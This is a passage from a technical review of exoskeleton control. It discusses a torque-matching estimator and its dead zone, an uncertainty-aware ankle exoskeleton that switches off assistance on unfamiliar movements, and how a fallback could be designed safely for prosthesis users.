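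The measured results were better than the guarantee. On recordings from 17 people, with five kinds of estimator, assistance was matched at least 97 per cent of the time for every person and joint. However, zero torque counts as matched, so a robot that never helped would score 100 per cent. In the exoskeleton trial, the thresholds averaged 8.1 Nm at the shoulder and 5.8 Nm at the elbow, and the exoskeleton gave the wearer no help below them.

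Five healthy people then performed four tasks not used for training: tracing a star with and without a 1.5-kilogram load, reaching up and down, and moving the load between two platforms. Their muscle activity averaged 8.9 per cent lower than when the exoskeleton simply followed the arm, and their movements were about as smooth. Without the dead zone, movements were less smooth and muscles worked harder than with it.

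Matching the wearer's torque is a good aim if the wearer intends that torque. During a spasm, the muscles produce a large torque that the wearer does not want. If the estimator estimated it correctly, the robot would push in the same direction, and this would meet the definition of matched assistance.

### Switching off in mid-stride

The ankle exoskeleton in *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (Tourk, Galoaa and colleagues, 2025) turns off its assistance when the wearer's movement appears to differ from its training data. Seven neural networks each estimate how far each leg has progressed through its stride. The researchers trained the networks on data from nine people walking and jogging on a treadmill, so the estimates tend to agree during those activities and disagree during others. If the variance of the estimates exceeds a threshold, the exoskeleton lets out its drive belt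 and applies no torque. The researchers set the threshold so that 99.5 per cent of the training data fell below it.

Three new users wore the device on an outdoor course that included ramps, stairs, sitting, jumping and picking things up. The detector recognised 90 per cent of the time they spent on unfamiliar activities, and 89 per cent of its warnings were correct. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 89.3 per cent. It did worst on a flight of unusually shallow steps, which it often classified as a ramp. Accuracy there was 71 per cent, compared with 89 per cent on a separate flight of ordinary stairs.

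The device took an average of 0.33 seconds to withdraw assistance after an unfamiliar movement began. Most of this delay came from a filter that smooths the uncertainty score over half a second. In 5 of 11 transitions, the wearer received badly timed torque during the delay, with an average peak of 17 Nm. With a shorter filter, the device would react faster but would withdraw assistance unnecessarily more often.

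An unfamiliar movement is not necessarily dangerous, and the controller could handle a familiar one badly. Tourk and colleagues did not measure near-falls or injuries, and they say that disengaging is not safe for everyone, particularly people who depend on the assistance. Those people may also walk in ways that are missing from the detector's training data, so a detector trained only on healthy users might turn off the assistance for much of a patient's ordinary walk.

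Switching off an ankle exoskeleton in mid-stride is probably reasonable if the wearer is healthy, because their own ankle can take over. A prosthesis user has no ankle of their own to do this. If a 70-kilogram person has all their weight on the front of the foot, ten centimetres ahead of the joint, the prosthetic ankle needs about 69 Nm to hold them up. If the motor's torque disappears at that moment, only springs, friction and the end stops remain, and the ankle may give way. Losing torque while the foot is in the air is less of a problem, although the toes may drop and catch the ground.

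A safe fallback for a prosthesis must therefore depend on whether the foot is bearing weight. Strong damping would slow a collapse while the foot is on the ground, and a damper is passive, so it could not drive the joint. When the foot is in the air, the motor might hold the toes up. None of the ankle policy's forty inputs measures the load on the foot, so choosing between these fallbacks would require another sensor. The switch to a fallback should also be gradual, as Tourk and colleagues recommend for their own device, because a sudden loss of torque is itself a disturbance.

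Even a well-chosen fallback starts late, and during a delay of a third of a second the wearer depends on the limits that hold for every input, such as the fixed range and the rate bound.
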